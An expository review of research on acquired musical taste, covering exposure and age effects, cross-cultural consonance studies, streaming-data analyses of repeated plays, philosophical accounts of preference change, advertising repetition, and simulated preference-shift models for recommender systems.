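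Holbrook and Schindler suggested that people may pass through a period of special sensitivity, like the one in which a gosling becomes attached to its mother, or that pressure from friends may be strongest at that age. Exposure might also explain the pattern. A woman of 60 has had 44 years to keep hearing the hits from when she was 16, and she may associate them with her first boyfriend. Carol Krumhansl and Justin Zupnick reported in 2013 that American students also liked music from the years when their parents were young. Hearing their parents' records at home can explain this, but a sensitive period in the teens can't.

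If people of 65 rate a hit of 1970 above one of 2014, a single survey also cannot show whether they have kept the taste of their youth or whether people of 65 in any generation prefer that sort of music. Surveys repeated over decades can separate these explanations, because if age alone mattered, the 65-year-olds of each decade would like the same genres. CultureCase (2025) summarises an analysis of French surveys covering four decades, which found that people are especially attached to the music in circulation when they were young. Tastes also differed by social class, and many people liked a wide mixture of genres.

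Listening habits keep changing after youth. The University of Gothenburg's *The older we get, the fewer favourite songs we have* (2025) describes an analysis of 15 years of listening data in which people's taste narrowed with age. According to Neuroscience News, the data cover more than 40,000 users, and the younger ones listened broadly to current popular music while the older ones had more personal habits. Older listeners still took up new music but kept returning to the songs of their youth. Their range may have narrowed because they lost curiosity or because they had learned what they like, and listening records alone can't show which.

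### Dissonance in Bolivia and in Boston

Western listeners find some combinations of notes smooth, or consonant, and others harsh, or dissonant. If everyone is born preferring consonance, exposure can explain little of that preference. Mencke and colleagues cite experiments in which newborns listened longer to consonant intervals than to dissonant ones. In 2014, however, Judy Plantinga and Sandra Trehub found no such preference in six-month-olds. After a few minutes' exposure, the infants listened longer to whichever kind they had just heard.

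In 2016 Josh McDermott and colleagues published a comparison of how pleasant five groups found consonant and dissonant chords. The most isolated group was the Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon and whose traditional music has no harmony. The others were people in a nearby town, people in the capital, La Paz, and Americans with and without musical training. The Tsimane' rated both kinds of chord as equally pleasant. Both groups of Spanish-speaking Bolivians preferred consonance somewhat, Americans without musical training preferred it more, and those with training preferred it most.

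When the researchers also played the Tsimane' laughter and gasps, they preferred the laughter, as Americans do, which suggests that they understood the task and were willing to give low ratings. They could also distinguish tones whose overtones fit a single harmonic series from tones whose overtones do not. People therefore most likely learn to prefer consonance by living with music that uses it. But the five groups also differ in schooling, income and much else, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. It also does not show how people learn the preference. Western music pairs consonance with endings, love songs and hymns, so association could contribute as much as repetition.

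McDermott (2012), in *Auditory Preferences and Aesthetics*, defines roughness as the quality listeners hear when a sound's intensity fluctuates between about 20 and 200 times a second, as when fingernails scrape a blackboard. The Tsimane' disliked rough sounds about as much as Americans did. Yet rough sounds are a staple of music in some cultures, and Western audiences have enjoyed distorted guitars since the 1950s. Roughness is thus a good candidate for an acquired taste in the strict sense, a sound that most people dislike on its own but many come to want in the right music.

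### Training and atonal music

Conventional musical training seems to make people less tolerant of dissonance. The American musicians in the 2016 comparison preferred consonance more strongly than other Americans did. In 2011 Delphine Dellacherie and colleagues found that people with more musical experience rated dissonant music as more unpleasant. People skilled in one musical system may be more likely to hear departures from it as mistakes.

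Atonal music makes these difficulties worse because it has no home note. Mencke and colleagues describe experiments in which both musicians and non-musicians remembered atonal melodies less well than tonal ones. Trained listeners kept tonal melodies in mind by naming the notes, but resorted to humming or whistling the atonal ones. People can still form some expectations about atonal music. After hearing a series that used all twelve notes, listeners reasonably expected that no note already heard would return.

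Studies of existing listeners can't show how much an open personality, repeated exposure and hearing the music as art each contribute to a liking for atonal music, because people who already liked it are more likely to go to concerts and take courses. An experiment would have to randomly assign newcomers to months of training, and none seems to have done this for atonal music.

In a smaller experiment, published in 2013, Neil McLachlan and colleagues trained non-musicians to match the pitches in a random selection of two-note chords. After ten sessions, people rated the chords they had practised as less dissonant than the ones they had not, whatever the tuning. The random selection rules out an explanation in which the practised chords simply sounded nicer to begin with. McLachlan and colleagues think that a chord sounds harsh partly because the listener can't work out which notes are in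 it. But people had also heard the practised chords more often, and the experiment had no second group who only listened to them, which would have shown whether the effort of identifying the notes mattered.

### Several weeks of an unfamiliar genre

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 Spotify users in Italy, Spain and Portugal, excluding anyone who listened to electronic music very often or already knew it well. The trial lasted 12 weeks. During the middle four, participants listened each weekday to a three-minute mix of four little-known electronic tracks, for a total of 20 mixes, or one hour of music. One group heard a different genre each day, from ambient to electroacoustic, while the other heard only trance. The researchers analysed data from the 94 people who took part regularly.

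The openness score, from 0 to 5, was the number of times people said yes when asked if they would listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. Openness rose slightly during the four weeks of listening, but a month after the listening stopped, the difference from the starting level was no longer statistically reliable. The median score was already 4 at the start, which left little room for a rise.

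The trial had no group that heard nothing, so the small rise may have come from participants answering the same questionnaire six times or wanting to please the researchers. Comparing the two groups can still show whether variety made a difference.

| Measure | A different genre each day | Trance only |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened the full playlist, median per session | 15 | 9 |
| Views of the full playlist, median per session | 11.5 | 3.5 |
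| Total of liking ratings, median per session | 9 | 13 |
| Score of 3 or more for openness, at the start and a month after listening | 73%, 86% | 76%, 82% |
| Agreement that electronic music is varied (1 to 5), before and after | 3.02, 4.21 | 3.19, 3.85 |

People who heard many genres explored more of the music and learned more about its range, but they did not like it more, and the groups did not differ reliably in openness. The trance group gave slightly higher ratings, though the difference was weak, so a service that selected music by ratings alone would have chosen trance for everyone.

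What the varied group learned also outlasted the change in openness. Before the trial, 79 per cent of them disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. Afterwards only about half did, and the figure was much the same a month later. The trance group hardly changed. The ratings of variety in the table are less reliable, because people gave both the before and after ratings at the end, recalling their earlier views from memory. The same final survey puts initial openness near the middle of the scale, but the questionnaire at the start shows that it was already high.

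Porcaro et al. (2022), in *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience*, had already interviewed listeners in focus groups and concluded that varied recommendations can help people notice nuances in music they disliked or did not know. The trial supports this for knowledge about a genre, after only one hour of listening in a month.

People seem to respond better when they choose the genre themselves. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) had more than 300 Spotify users pick a genre to explore over six weeks and saved playlists from it to their accounts. By the end, the users' most-played tracks had moved somewhat closer to the chosen genre. Playing the saved playlists would shift this measure, so the result shows that people listened but not how much they would have kept listening without the tool.

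*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take to a genre more readily when they approach it in stages. Participants named 20 songs they enjoyed and an unfamiliar genre they wanted to like, then rated six batches of 20 music videos within 14 days. Some went straight to the new genre. Others began near their existing taste and moved towards the new genre, following either a fixed path or one that a program adjusted after each like or dislike.

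People who moved gradually to the new genre liked 34 per cent of the songs they got from it, compared with 12 per cent for people who went straight to it. At the end, the gradual group rated their affinity with the genre at 4.87 out of 7, and the other group rated theirs at 1.94. The group that went straight to the genre had started with the higher affinity but lost it quickly.

These differences are large, but only 21 people finished, including just six who went straight to the genre, and some of the 21 worked for the music video company that supplied the data. The gradual paths may also have led people to songs in the new genre that resembled their old favourites, in which case they found the part of the genre that suited them and their tastes changed little. Nobody checked whether the affinity lasted. There seems to be no trial from 2026 with both an unexposed group and a later follow-up.

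### What changes when someone acquires a taste

A man may find free jazz unbearable at 20 and love it at 35. Economists and philosophers disagree about how to explain the change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that his tastes have stayed the same. On their account, people want the enjoyment they produce from records and concerts, using time and skill, rather than the records and concerts themselves. Listening builds the skill, which economists now call consumption capital, so an hour of free jazz gives the man more enjoyment at 35 than it did at 20. Each unit of enjoyment therefore takes him less time, and he seeks more of it for the same reason that he would buy more of any good whose price fell.

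The argument implies that listening time is a poor measure of how far someone's appreciation has grown. Suppose that enjoyment equals hours multiplied by skill, and that a listener's skill doubles. He now needs half as much time for the same enjoyment. If his demand responds strongly and he wants four times as much enjoyment, he will listen for twice as many hours. If it responds weakly and he wants only 1.4 times as much, he will listen for about 30 per cent fewer hours.

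Nobody can observe the underlying taste that the theory assumes is fixed, so an economist can describe any change in what people enjoy as a change in capital, even one produced by pairing a song with pleasant pictures. Stigler and Becker treat advertising in much this way, as adding to the consumer's real or imagined knowledge. The idea of growing skill is useful, but their version doesn't distinguish someone who hears more in the music from someone who was talked into liking it.

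Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) argues that the cause of a preference matters. Its title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If people's wants have shrunk to fit what they can get, Elster argues, satisfying those wants is weak evidence of a good society. He calls these adaptive preferences, and he separates them from deliberate efforts to change one's own character and from preferences that come from trying the alternatives. If the man likes free jazz only because the local club plays nothing else, his preference should weaken when other clubs open, but not if he has already heard plenty of other music.

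But nobody forms preferences with unlimited options, and adjusting to what is available is often wise. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people can have good reason to act on adaptive preferences, at least when they would endorse them on reflection. Elster's examples also mostly involve people thinking less of what they can't have. The woman who came to like a song through her radio station thinks more of that song, and may think no less of anything else.

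Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) concerns people who set out to acquire a value. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which bores her. She can't yet act on the music's value because she doesn't grasp it, and if she acted only for a good grade, she would have no reason to continue after getting it. Callard argues that the student acts on a reason she knows is incomplete. She may promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, but she treats the chocolate as a stand-in for something she expects to understand better later. On this account, her effort is rational, and she is partly responsible for the taste she acquires.

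A cult recruit could describe himself in the same words as the student. He too senses that his present reasons are poor and trusts that he will see the point later, but by the time he sees it and calls the effort a success, the cult has shaped his judgment. Callard explains how changing oneself can be reasonable, but someone partway through the change needs a way to tell real values from false ones, and the student can't yet do that. Her account also covers few ordinary listeners, since most people who grow to like a style never planned to.

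In *Acquired Taste* (2007), Kevin Melchionne is more suspicious of deliberate efforts to like something. He uses the term only for tastes that people acquire on purpose, which is narrower than its use here. We ordinarily discover that we like something, but with an acquired taste we first decide that we want to like it, perhaps because friends or critics do, and then keep at it until we enjoy it. Because we want to enjoy it, we have a motive to believe that we do, so self-deception is a constant risk. Melchionne still thinks that acquired tastes help people get past their first reactions, and that the danger lies in relying on them too much. But people with such a motive may still learn to hear more, as when a student who took up opera to impress her in-laws becomes able to follow every voice in a quartet.

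### Perceiving more, or only liking more

These accounts suggest asking what a person's new liking depends on. She may have learned to notice more of a work's qualities and like it because of them. Or repetition, company or publicity may have made her like it, in which case they would have raised her liking about as much for a work that lacked those qualities. An experimenter could have one group spend a month with a symphony and another spend a month with a version whose passages have been shuffled. If both groups came to like their version equally, the way the symphony fits together would have contributed nothing to the liking.

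Researchers can rarely run this comparison on a taste someone already has. They can look for four signs instead, but each gives both false positives and false negatives.

| Sign of a learned taste | A learned taste may lack it | A conditioned taste may show it |
|---|---|---|
| She can tell similar works apart, or spot an altered passage | The test asks about features she doesn't care about | Repetition taught her the details, but she likes the work for another reason |
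| She can say what is good about the work | She hears it but has no words for it | She is repeating a review, or inventing reasons afterwards |
| The liking lasts after exposure stops | She is out of practice | Pleasant associations also last |
| She endorses the taste on reflection | She is embarrassed by it | She judges the taste by means of the taste |

Finer discrimination is the easiest sign of an acquired taste to measure, but it shows only that someone has learned something. The listeners who learned the rules in Loui and Wessel's experiment did not come to like the music. A better test is whether a person's enjoyment depends on the details they have learned to notice. If a woman enjoys a quartet for its inner voices, she should give a lower rating to a version that simplifies them, while a newcomer's rating should hardly change.

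The reasons people give for their tastes are weaker evidence, because people produce them readily. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain the choice. Most did not notice the switch, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. A stated reason is more convincing when it predicts other preferences. Someone who says she likes bossa nova for its harmonies should prefer a new song with rich harmonies to one with only the rhythm and the soft singing.

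A preference that lasts is more than a passing mood, but it may be either learned or conditioned. In their summary of conditioning experiments, Hofmann and colleagues found that conditioned liking weakened but did not disappear after people repeatedly encountered the item without the pleasant thing it had been paired with. Cutting's slides still affected his students' preferences weeks later, with no sign that the students had learned to see more in the paintings. Learned tastes can also fade, as a language does when someone stops speaking it. They should then return faster than they first developed, which researchers could measure by timing a second round of exposure.

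Whether a listener endorses a change in her taste depends on when she is asked. Beforehand, she doesn't know what she would be getting. Afterwards, she may approve only because the change has worked, which is the difficulty with Callard's student. People in the trials by Liang and Willemsen and by Nonnemaker and colleagues chose the genre in advance, which at least rules out a taste that someone else wanted for them. It also helps to tell the listener how the change came about. If she learns that a label paid the station to play the song 200 times and she still thinks well of it, her approval counts for more than if nobody had told her.

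Both processes often occur in the same person, one after the other. The woman who likes bossa nova because of her friend's dinner parties has a conditioned taste, and she would fail most of these tests after a year. But the association keeps her listening, and over another five years she may begin to hear how the guitar pulls against the voice. By then she might still like the music even if she quarrelled with the friend.

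## Streaming records and repeated advertisements

The trials in which people tried an unfamiliar genre lasted a few weeks and involved at most a few hundred people. Streaming services have records of millions of listeners over years, including the moment someone skips a song. But these records contain no ratings, and listeners mostly decide how often they hear a song. Advertisers have also counted repetitions for decades, because they pay for each one.

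### Forty plays of a new song

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, used records from Deezer, the streaming service where they worked. They wanted songs that listeners didn't know yet, so they chose seven albums released on 19 November 2021 and followed them for two months. The albums ranged from French rap to international pop and had 124 tracks. The researchers kept only listeners with at least 40 exposures to one of the tracks and discarded any exposures after the fortieth, which left 125,000 people and more than nine million exposures. They counted a song as listened to if it played for at least 30 seconds, the point at which services usually pay for a play. They counted anything shorter as an exposure without listening and took it as a lack of interest.

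The share of exposures that lasted 30 seconds rose, peaked and then slowly fell. To find the peak, the researchers fitted a probit model, which assumes that a hidden level of interest, *y*, lies behind each decision to listen or skip:

*y* = 0.7952 + 0.0048*x* − 0.0002*x*²

Here *x* is the exposure number. Interest peaks at the 12th exposure, where another exposure adds nothing (*x* = 0.0048/0.0004 = 12). The probability of listening is the share of a standard bell curve below *y*.

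| Exposure | *y* | Probability of listening for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 78.8% |
| 12 | 0.824 | 79.5% |
| 23 | 0.800 | 78.8% |
| 40 | 0.667 | 74.8% |

Of 1,000 such listeners, 788 would keep the song on at the first exposure, 795 at the twelfth and 748 at the fortieth. The rise is less than one percentage point, and the fall afterwards is nearly five. The paper gives the squared term to only a single digit, so the rise could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 point and the fall from 2.5 to 7. The real curve is also lopsided, so a parabola may put its peak too high or too low.

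The researchers report that the curve is statistically reliable, but with about 225,000 exposures at each step, chance would move the share by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so almost any real bend would pass the test. In the model's units, where the random variation in a single decision has a standard deviation of 1, interest rises by 0.024 between the first exposure and the twelfth. Bornstein's average for laboratory ratings implies a gain of about 0.54 standard deviations. The two scales differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

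Part of the gap probably comes from using skips to measure liking. A listener whose opinion of a song rises from 6 out of 10 to 9 will let it play past 30 seconds both times, so the records miss the improvement. The listeners were also mostly fans of these artists, as the researchers point out, and people who already like something have less to gain from exposure. The records therefore suggest that repetition hardly changes how often fans skip a new song, but they don't show how much more fans enjoy it.

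Sguerra and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30 classic rock albums, including *Nevermind* and *The Dark Side of the Moon*, using records from 19,000 people. Listening fell slowly from the beginning. Because the data showed only a decline, the fitted parabola peaked at exposure −32, an impossible count. The researchers explain the decline with the two-factor theory, since people who already know a song have finished habituating to it and further listening only adds tedium. If most of these people had known the albums for years, the decline also suggests that earlier tedium had faded before the two months began, because otherwise they would have had little interest left to lose.

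Interest in four tracks from Adele's album *30* peaked after different numbers of exposures, which Sguerra and colleagues attribute to how familiar each song sounded to her fans. Listeners aged 21 or under started with less interest than older ones, but gained more and lost it faster. Both comparisons would help a streaming service decide when to stop playing a song, but neither shows what caused the differences.

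### Listeners who disappear from the records

The 2022 curve includes only people who reached forty exposures to a song in two months, or about one every day and a half. Anyone who tired of the song after eight plays is missing from every point on the curve, even the earliest, because the researchers selected listeners by whether they went on to reach forty.

Their filter does prevent a different mistake. Suppose 100 people try a song. Fifty love it and listen past 30 seconds 90 per cent of the time. The other fifty are lukewarm, get past 30 seconds 50 per cent of the time and give up after five exposures. The average rises from 70 per cent over the first five exposures to 90 per cent from the sixth on, although nobody has changed their mind. Keeping the same people throughout removes this false rise, but the result then applies only to the people who stayed.

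Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, included people who stopped earlier. They followed tracks released in August 2022 until December and grouped the records by each listener's total exposures to each track. They also raised the threshold for counting a listen from 30 seconds to more than 80 per cent of the track. At the first exposure, about 62 per cent listened in every group. Interest then only declined among listeners who ended with 5 to 16 exposures. In the groups that ended with 17 to 27, 28 to 38 and 39 to 50, it rose and then fell, and the peak was higher in the groups with more exposures.

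The difference between the groups doesn't establish that people need to hear a song many times before they like it. Listeners ended up in the lowest group because they stopped playing the song, and people usually stop when they lose interest. Grouping listeners by how often they played a song would produce this pattern even if repetition had no effect and each listener's interest rose or fell for other reasons. The groups' equal skipping at the first exposure is more informative, because it shows that how people treated a song the first time didn't predict how often they would play it. If the heaviest listeners had been keenest from the beginning, they should have skipped less at that point, unless curiosity made nearly everyone equally patient.

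In a follow-up, *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) analyzed 11 million interactions by 40,600 Deezer users. The tendency to listen peaked after about 10 plays. Fewer and fewer listeners remained at higher counts, so the later part of this curve has the problem that the 2022 filter avoided. The researchers also sampled pairs of listeners and tracks by their number of plays, to represent heavy repetition better than a random sample would. In the full records, the median was one play per listener and track, so at least half of the pairs have no repeat plays from which to draw a curve.

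| Records | Who the researchers kept | What counted as listening | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, new albums | People with 40 exposures to a track | 30 seconds | Peaked at 12 exposures |
| 2022, classic rock | People streaming albums at least 25 years old | 30 seconds | Fell throughout |
| 2023, new tracks | People with 5 to 50 exposures, in four groups | Over 80% of the track | Fell in the lowest group, rose and fell in the others |
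| 2025, tracks new to the listener | Pairs with up to 57 plays, sampled by number of plays | 30 seconds | Peaked at about 10 plays |

The 2025 study also found that people were especially unlikely to skip a song when it repeated immediately, as when someone plays it on a loop, or about 24 hours after the last play. A habit such as a morning commute could explain the 24-hour pattern. Ten plays on ten mornings and ten plays in one evening are probably signs of different things, so a count of plays alone leaves out something important.

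Recommendation programs commonly treat more plays as a sign of more liking. Sguerra and colleagues replaced the plain play count with weights based on how listeners typically behave after a given number of plays and a given gap between them. Allowing for boredom in this way improved the suggestions slightly. On the Deezer data, the program's ten suggestions included 2.47 per cent of the songs held back for testing, compared with 2.39 per cent for the plain count.

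Changes in liking may also reflect the passage of time. By a listener's fortieth exposure to a new album, other records have come out and her friends have stopped talking about this one. Researchers could separate the effect of repetition from that of the album's age by comparing people who reached their twelfth exposure in the first week with people who reached it in the sixth.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Before They Were Cool*, show that an artist's average plays per listener can fall even as the original fans become more loyal. They used 21.1 billion plays from 2005 to 2013 by 594,415 users of Last.fm, a site that records what its users listen to. They looked for months in which an artist's number of new listeners tripled without a new release, for example after a film used a song. Plays per listener then fell by 9 per cent compared with similar artists. But among people who had played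 the artist before the surge, only 25.8 per cent stopped over the next six months, against 29.1 per cent of the comparison artists' fans.

Early fans who kept listening also gave a larger share of their plays to the song that had attracted the newcomers. If hearing the song everywhere had tired them of it, that share should have fallen. But Chen and colleagues couldn't count how often anyone heard the song on the radio or in a cinema, so this is evidence about sudden popularity and only indirectly about repetition.

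### Predicting when a listener will skip

Most of the 2023 paper is about Ex2Vec, a model that predicts whether a particular person will listen to a particular song at the next exposure. It represents each listener and each song as a point in a space of 64 dimensions. The distance between the two points stands for how unfamiliar or difficult the song is for her. Each play brings the song closer, and the effect of the play fades with time:

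distance = starting distance − λ × the sum, over past plays, of (time since the play + *c*)^(−0.5)

The distance can't go below zero. The number λ, which differs between listeners, sets how far a play moves the song, and *c* stops a play a few seconds ago from having an enormous effect. The model calculates interest as a quadratic function of distance, highest at a middle distance and lower for songs that are closer or farther away.

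In an invented example, a song starts at a distance of 5, the listener's favourite distance is 2, λ is 1 and *c* is small enough to ignore. She plays the song once a day. A day after her first play the distance is 4, and after her fourth it is about 2.2, close to her favourite. After ten plays the distance is 0 and she is sick of the song. If she then leaves it alone for 30 more days, the distance grows back to 3.3, and one or two plays make the song attractive again.

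Ex2Vec therefore treats tiring of a song as the result of knowing it too well, and recovery as forgetting. This is closer to Berlyne's account of falling complexity than to accounts in which tedium builds up separately. Playing a song changes only the listener's distance to that song, so she can discover the Rolling Stones without moving away from the Beatles. The researchers designed it this way in response to a model by Mihaela Curmei and colleagues that moves a listener's whole taste towards whatever she encounters. They acknowledge a limitation of this design: hearing one song has no effect on her interest in similar ones, so Ex2Vec can't represent liking that spreads to a style.

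The researchers tested the model, Ex2Vec, on 3,600 people and 878 tracks. For each person, they removed every exposure to a few tracks from the training data, then used the model to predict which of those exposures would end in listening. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of listens and the share of skips predicted correctly, is 50 per cent for random guessing. Ex2Vec scored 64.3 per cent. Predicting that a listener will do whatever she did last time scored 59.9 per cent, and three other models based on the timing of past plays scored between 57.5 and 58.2 per cent.

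A lead of 4.4 points over such a simple rule is real but modest. It is also weak evidence for the inverted U, because the comparison didn't include a version of Ex2Vec in which interest only rises as a song gets closer. Much of the advantage might come from learning a separate position for each listener and each song. Some of the remaining errors may arise because people skip songs for many reasons that have little to do with how often they have heard them, such as a phone call or the wrong mood.

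### How many times to show an advertisement

Advertisers call the early part of the curve wear-in, when repetition makes people respond better to an advertisement, and the later part wear-out, when repetition makes them respond worse. By 1979, when Naples published *Effective Frequency*, a review for the advertising industry, advertisers already saw the number of exposures a person needs as one of their most pressing research questions.

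Schmidt and Eisend's 2015 meta-analysis of experiments, *Advertising Repetition*, found that attitudes peak at about ten exposures. Recall rises in a straight line and doesn't level off before the eighth exposure. An advertiser who measures only memory could therefore keep repeating an advertisement after people have started to like it less. The peak in attitudes is close to the figures of 10 and 12 from Deezer, but this may be partly coincidence, since even songs from the same Adele album peaked at different points. People in advertising experiments, unlike people streaming music, also usually can't leave when they have had enough.

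Spacing out exposures affects both attitudes and memory. According to New Neuromarketing's *Want to get your brand 'on top of mind'?*, a blog summary of the meta-analysis, repetition improved attitudes to a brand more when the exposures were spaced out and people weren't very involved. Janiszewski, Noel and Sawyer (2003) combined 97 experiments on learning words and found that how much spacing helps memory depends on the material and on how people encounter it. Their results don't show whether spacing makes people like the material more.

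Another way to delay wear-out is to vary the advertisement. David Schumann, Richard Petty and Scott Clemons reported in 1990 that superficial changes, such as a new layout, helped when people had little reason to think about the product, while changes to the arguments helped when they had more reason to. A campaign that makes only superficial changes resembles a musical formula, because the brand and the message stay the same while the surface changes. If liking for one version carries over to others through the features they share, the brand can benefit from every version while audiences have less time to get bored with each one.

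Online platforms now limit repeated advertisements separately for each person. According to *Reach Measurement, Optimization and Frequency Capping In Targeted Online Advertising Under k-Anonymity* (2025), brand campaigns usually aim to show as many advertisements as possible without showing any one person more than a fixed number. *R&F-Inventory* (2026) gives the example of a limit of three exposures in any seven days. Such a limit does not depend on whether the person likes the advertisement.

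An advertising system can also be trained to repeat advertisements less often. *Ads Recommendation in a Collapsed and Entangled World* (2024) describes one that learns from past showings to predict how people will respond. In training, its engineers gave more weight to an ignored repeat than to an ignored first showing, and more still if the person had seen the same or a similar advertisement many times. The system then predicts a weaker response to repeats and shows them less. The engineers added this weight because repetition can spoil people's experience of the service in ways that ignored advertisements don't fully reflect.

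Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, used a theoretical model to find the best schedule for repeating an advertisement. In the model, each showing brings a benefit that depends only on how many came before it, minus the annoyance left over from earlier showings, which shrinks by a fixed proportion each day. For four showings over ten days, the best schedule is almost even, at days 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10, if half the annoyance remains after a day. If 90 per cent remains, the middle two showings move to days 1.4 and 8.6. If 98 per cent remains, the best schedule is two showings back to back at the start and two at the end.

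The last schedule looks absurd. It results from the model's assumption that two showings in a row bring as much benefit as two a week apart. Darmasubramanian and colleagues tested their schedules only in their own model. They cite estimates of δ for real audiences between 0.7 and 0.99, but these mean little without a unit of time. If δ is 0.98 per hour, about 62 per cent of the annoyance remains after a day, but if it is 0.98 per day, 98 per cent remains.

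### Field experiments on repetition

Selection can make the average response to a song rise with repeated plays, because the people who like it least stop listening, but it can make the click rate for an advertisement fall, because the most interested people click and are not shown it again. Suppose a website shows an advertisement repeatedly to 1,000 people, stopping for each person who clicks. A hundred of them have a 20 per cent chance of clicking each time, and the other 900 never click. The click rate is 2 per cent at the first showing. By the tenth, only about 13 of the interested people are left and the rate is 0.3 per cent, so the advertisement seems to have worn out although nobody's response to it has changed.

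Sahni (2011), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, randomly varied how many online advertisements people saw and when they saw them, which makes the results hard to explain by selection. People were more likely to buy the product if the earlier advertisements had been spread out than if they had come close together, even when spreading them out moved some of them further from the purchase. This conflicts with the assumption that timing matters only through annoyance.

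In *An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Retargeted Advertising*, Sahni, Narayanan and Kalyanam (2019) tested retargeting, which means showing banners to people who have already visited a seller's website. For an online seller of home-improvement products, retargeting caused 14.6 per cent more users to return. The banners could have done this by reminding people of the shop, without making anyone like it more. Few randomised trials vary how often people see a single advertisement, and none seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

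Such trials need to be large. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) put the overall effect of advertising lower than earlier summaries had, and the difference in effect between five and ten showings is likely to be smaller still. Researchers also have to decide how long to keep measuring. *When do you Zap* (Rajaram, Manchanda and Schwartz, 2019), a study of the gaps between advertising breaks in streamed video, separates viewers who leave during the advertisements from those who leave later, during the programme. An experiment that counted only the first group would miss some of the viewers lost to too many breaks.

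### From plays to liking

Tran, Sguerra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the past*, collected nearly 900 million Deezer plays and kept only those the listener had selected, because plays suggested by the service are weaker evidence of what the listener wants. In the sessions they tried to predict, about 84 per cent of the tracks were repeats. Excluding suggested plays makes sense for predicting the next session, but those plays are more useful for studying the effect of exposure, since the service can suggest a track before the listener likes it.

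Even the plays that a streaming service suggests aren't random, because it picks songs it predicts the listener will enjoy. Replays may also miss some of what people want. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) reports that listeners stream familiar music more often than unfamiliar music, yet also want to broaden their tastes. A service that counted only plays would have little evidence of that wish.

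Streaming records are good evidence of when people begin to skip a song, how long they stay away from it and whether they come back, but they can't show how much of this behaviour was due to repetition. A service could find out by randomly assigning listeners to groups and adding a new song to their playlists 0, 3, 12 or 30 times over a month. Everyone would then rate that song and another new song in the same style.

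The analysis would have to include people who skipped the song every time or cancelled their subscriptions halfway through, since dropping them would bring back the selection problem. A month after the last insertion, the service could check who still played the song without a suggestion. Services already run randomised tests of their recommendations, so the main extra work would be asking people what they thought. No service seems to have published such a trial.

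## Simulated audiences whose tastes shift

Without trials of that kind, researchers who study how months of recommendations change people's taste have mostly simulated both the listeners and the recommendation service. They can observe a simulated listener's taste directly, but they also set the rule that determines how she responds to repetition.

### Taste as a list of numbers

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, proposed rules for three effects from psychology: mere exposure, reinforcement and a return to a baseline. They represent each work as a vector, a list of numbers for its features, and a person's taste as a vector of the same length. To get the person's rating, they multiply each feature of the work by the matching number in the person's taste, add up the results (the inner product) and then add random noise.

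In an invented example, songs have two features, acoustic sound and speed, and 0 means average. A song at (0.6, 0.8) is fairly acoustic and fast. A listener whose taste is (0.3, −0.85) mildly likes acoustic music and strongly dislikes fast music, so without noise she rates the song 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.85 × 0.8 = −0.5.

The rule for mere exposure is

new taste = old taste + γ × (work − old taste)

where γ is the step size, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, each exposure moves her taste a tenth of the remaining way towards the song. A listener whose taste matched this song exactly would rate it 1, and each exposure closes a tenth of the gap between her rating and 1. After *n* exposures,

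rating = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9ⁿ

The simulated listener's rating of the song rises to −0.35 after one exposure, becomes barely positive after four and reaches about 0.48 after ten. Because the rule changes her taste and not just her opinion of this song, her ratings of other songs change too.

| Exposures to the song | The song (0.6, 0.8) | A fast song she has never heard (0, 1) | An old, slow favourite (0.8, −0.6) |
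|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.85 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

The model therefore assumes that liking spreads to similar works, which experimenters have found only under some conditions.

### Surprise and the baseline

Curmei and colleagues call their second rule operant conditioning, the psychologist's term for reinforcement. It depends on surprise, meaning how the latest rating compares with an average of earlier ones. A pleasant surprise moves taste towards the work and a disappointment moves it towards the work's opposite, with bigger surprises moving it further.

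The printed formula for surprise appears to have the wrong sign. It takes the arctangent of the past average minus the current rating, so surprise is negative whenever a song turns out better than expected, and listeners would turn against every such song. But in the paper's text, a listener who expects 0 and hears something she likes has a positive surprise. The subtraction should almost certainly be reversed, and the simulated listeners behave as if it were. The paper also gives the arctangent a range of −1 to 1, when the true range is about −1.57 to 1.57, but this error matters little with steps of 0.1.

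With the sign corrected, disappointments change a rating more than pleasant surprises do. A rating of 0.6 is 0.4 below the top of the scale and 1.6 above the bottom, so a disappointment lowers it four times as much as an equally large pleasant surprise raises it. Curmei and colleagues noticed this asymmetry in their simulations and thought real users might not share it.

The third rule, hedonic adaptation, moves taste a fixed fraction of the way back to a constant baseline, whatever is playing. Suppose the listener's original taste is her baseline and the service plays her the fast, acoustic song indefinitely. If exposure pulls with a strength of 0.1 and the baseline with 0.01, her rating of it settles at 0.86 instead of 1. If they pull equally, it settles at 0.25.

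### What the recommenders did to taste

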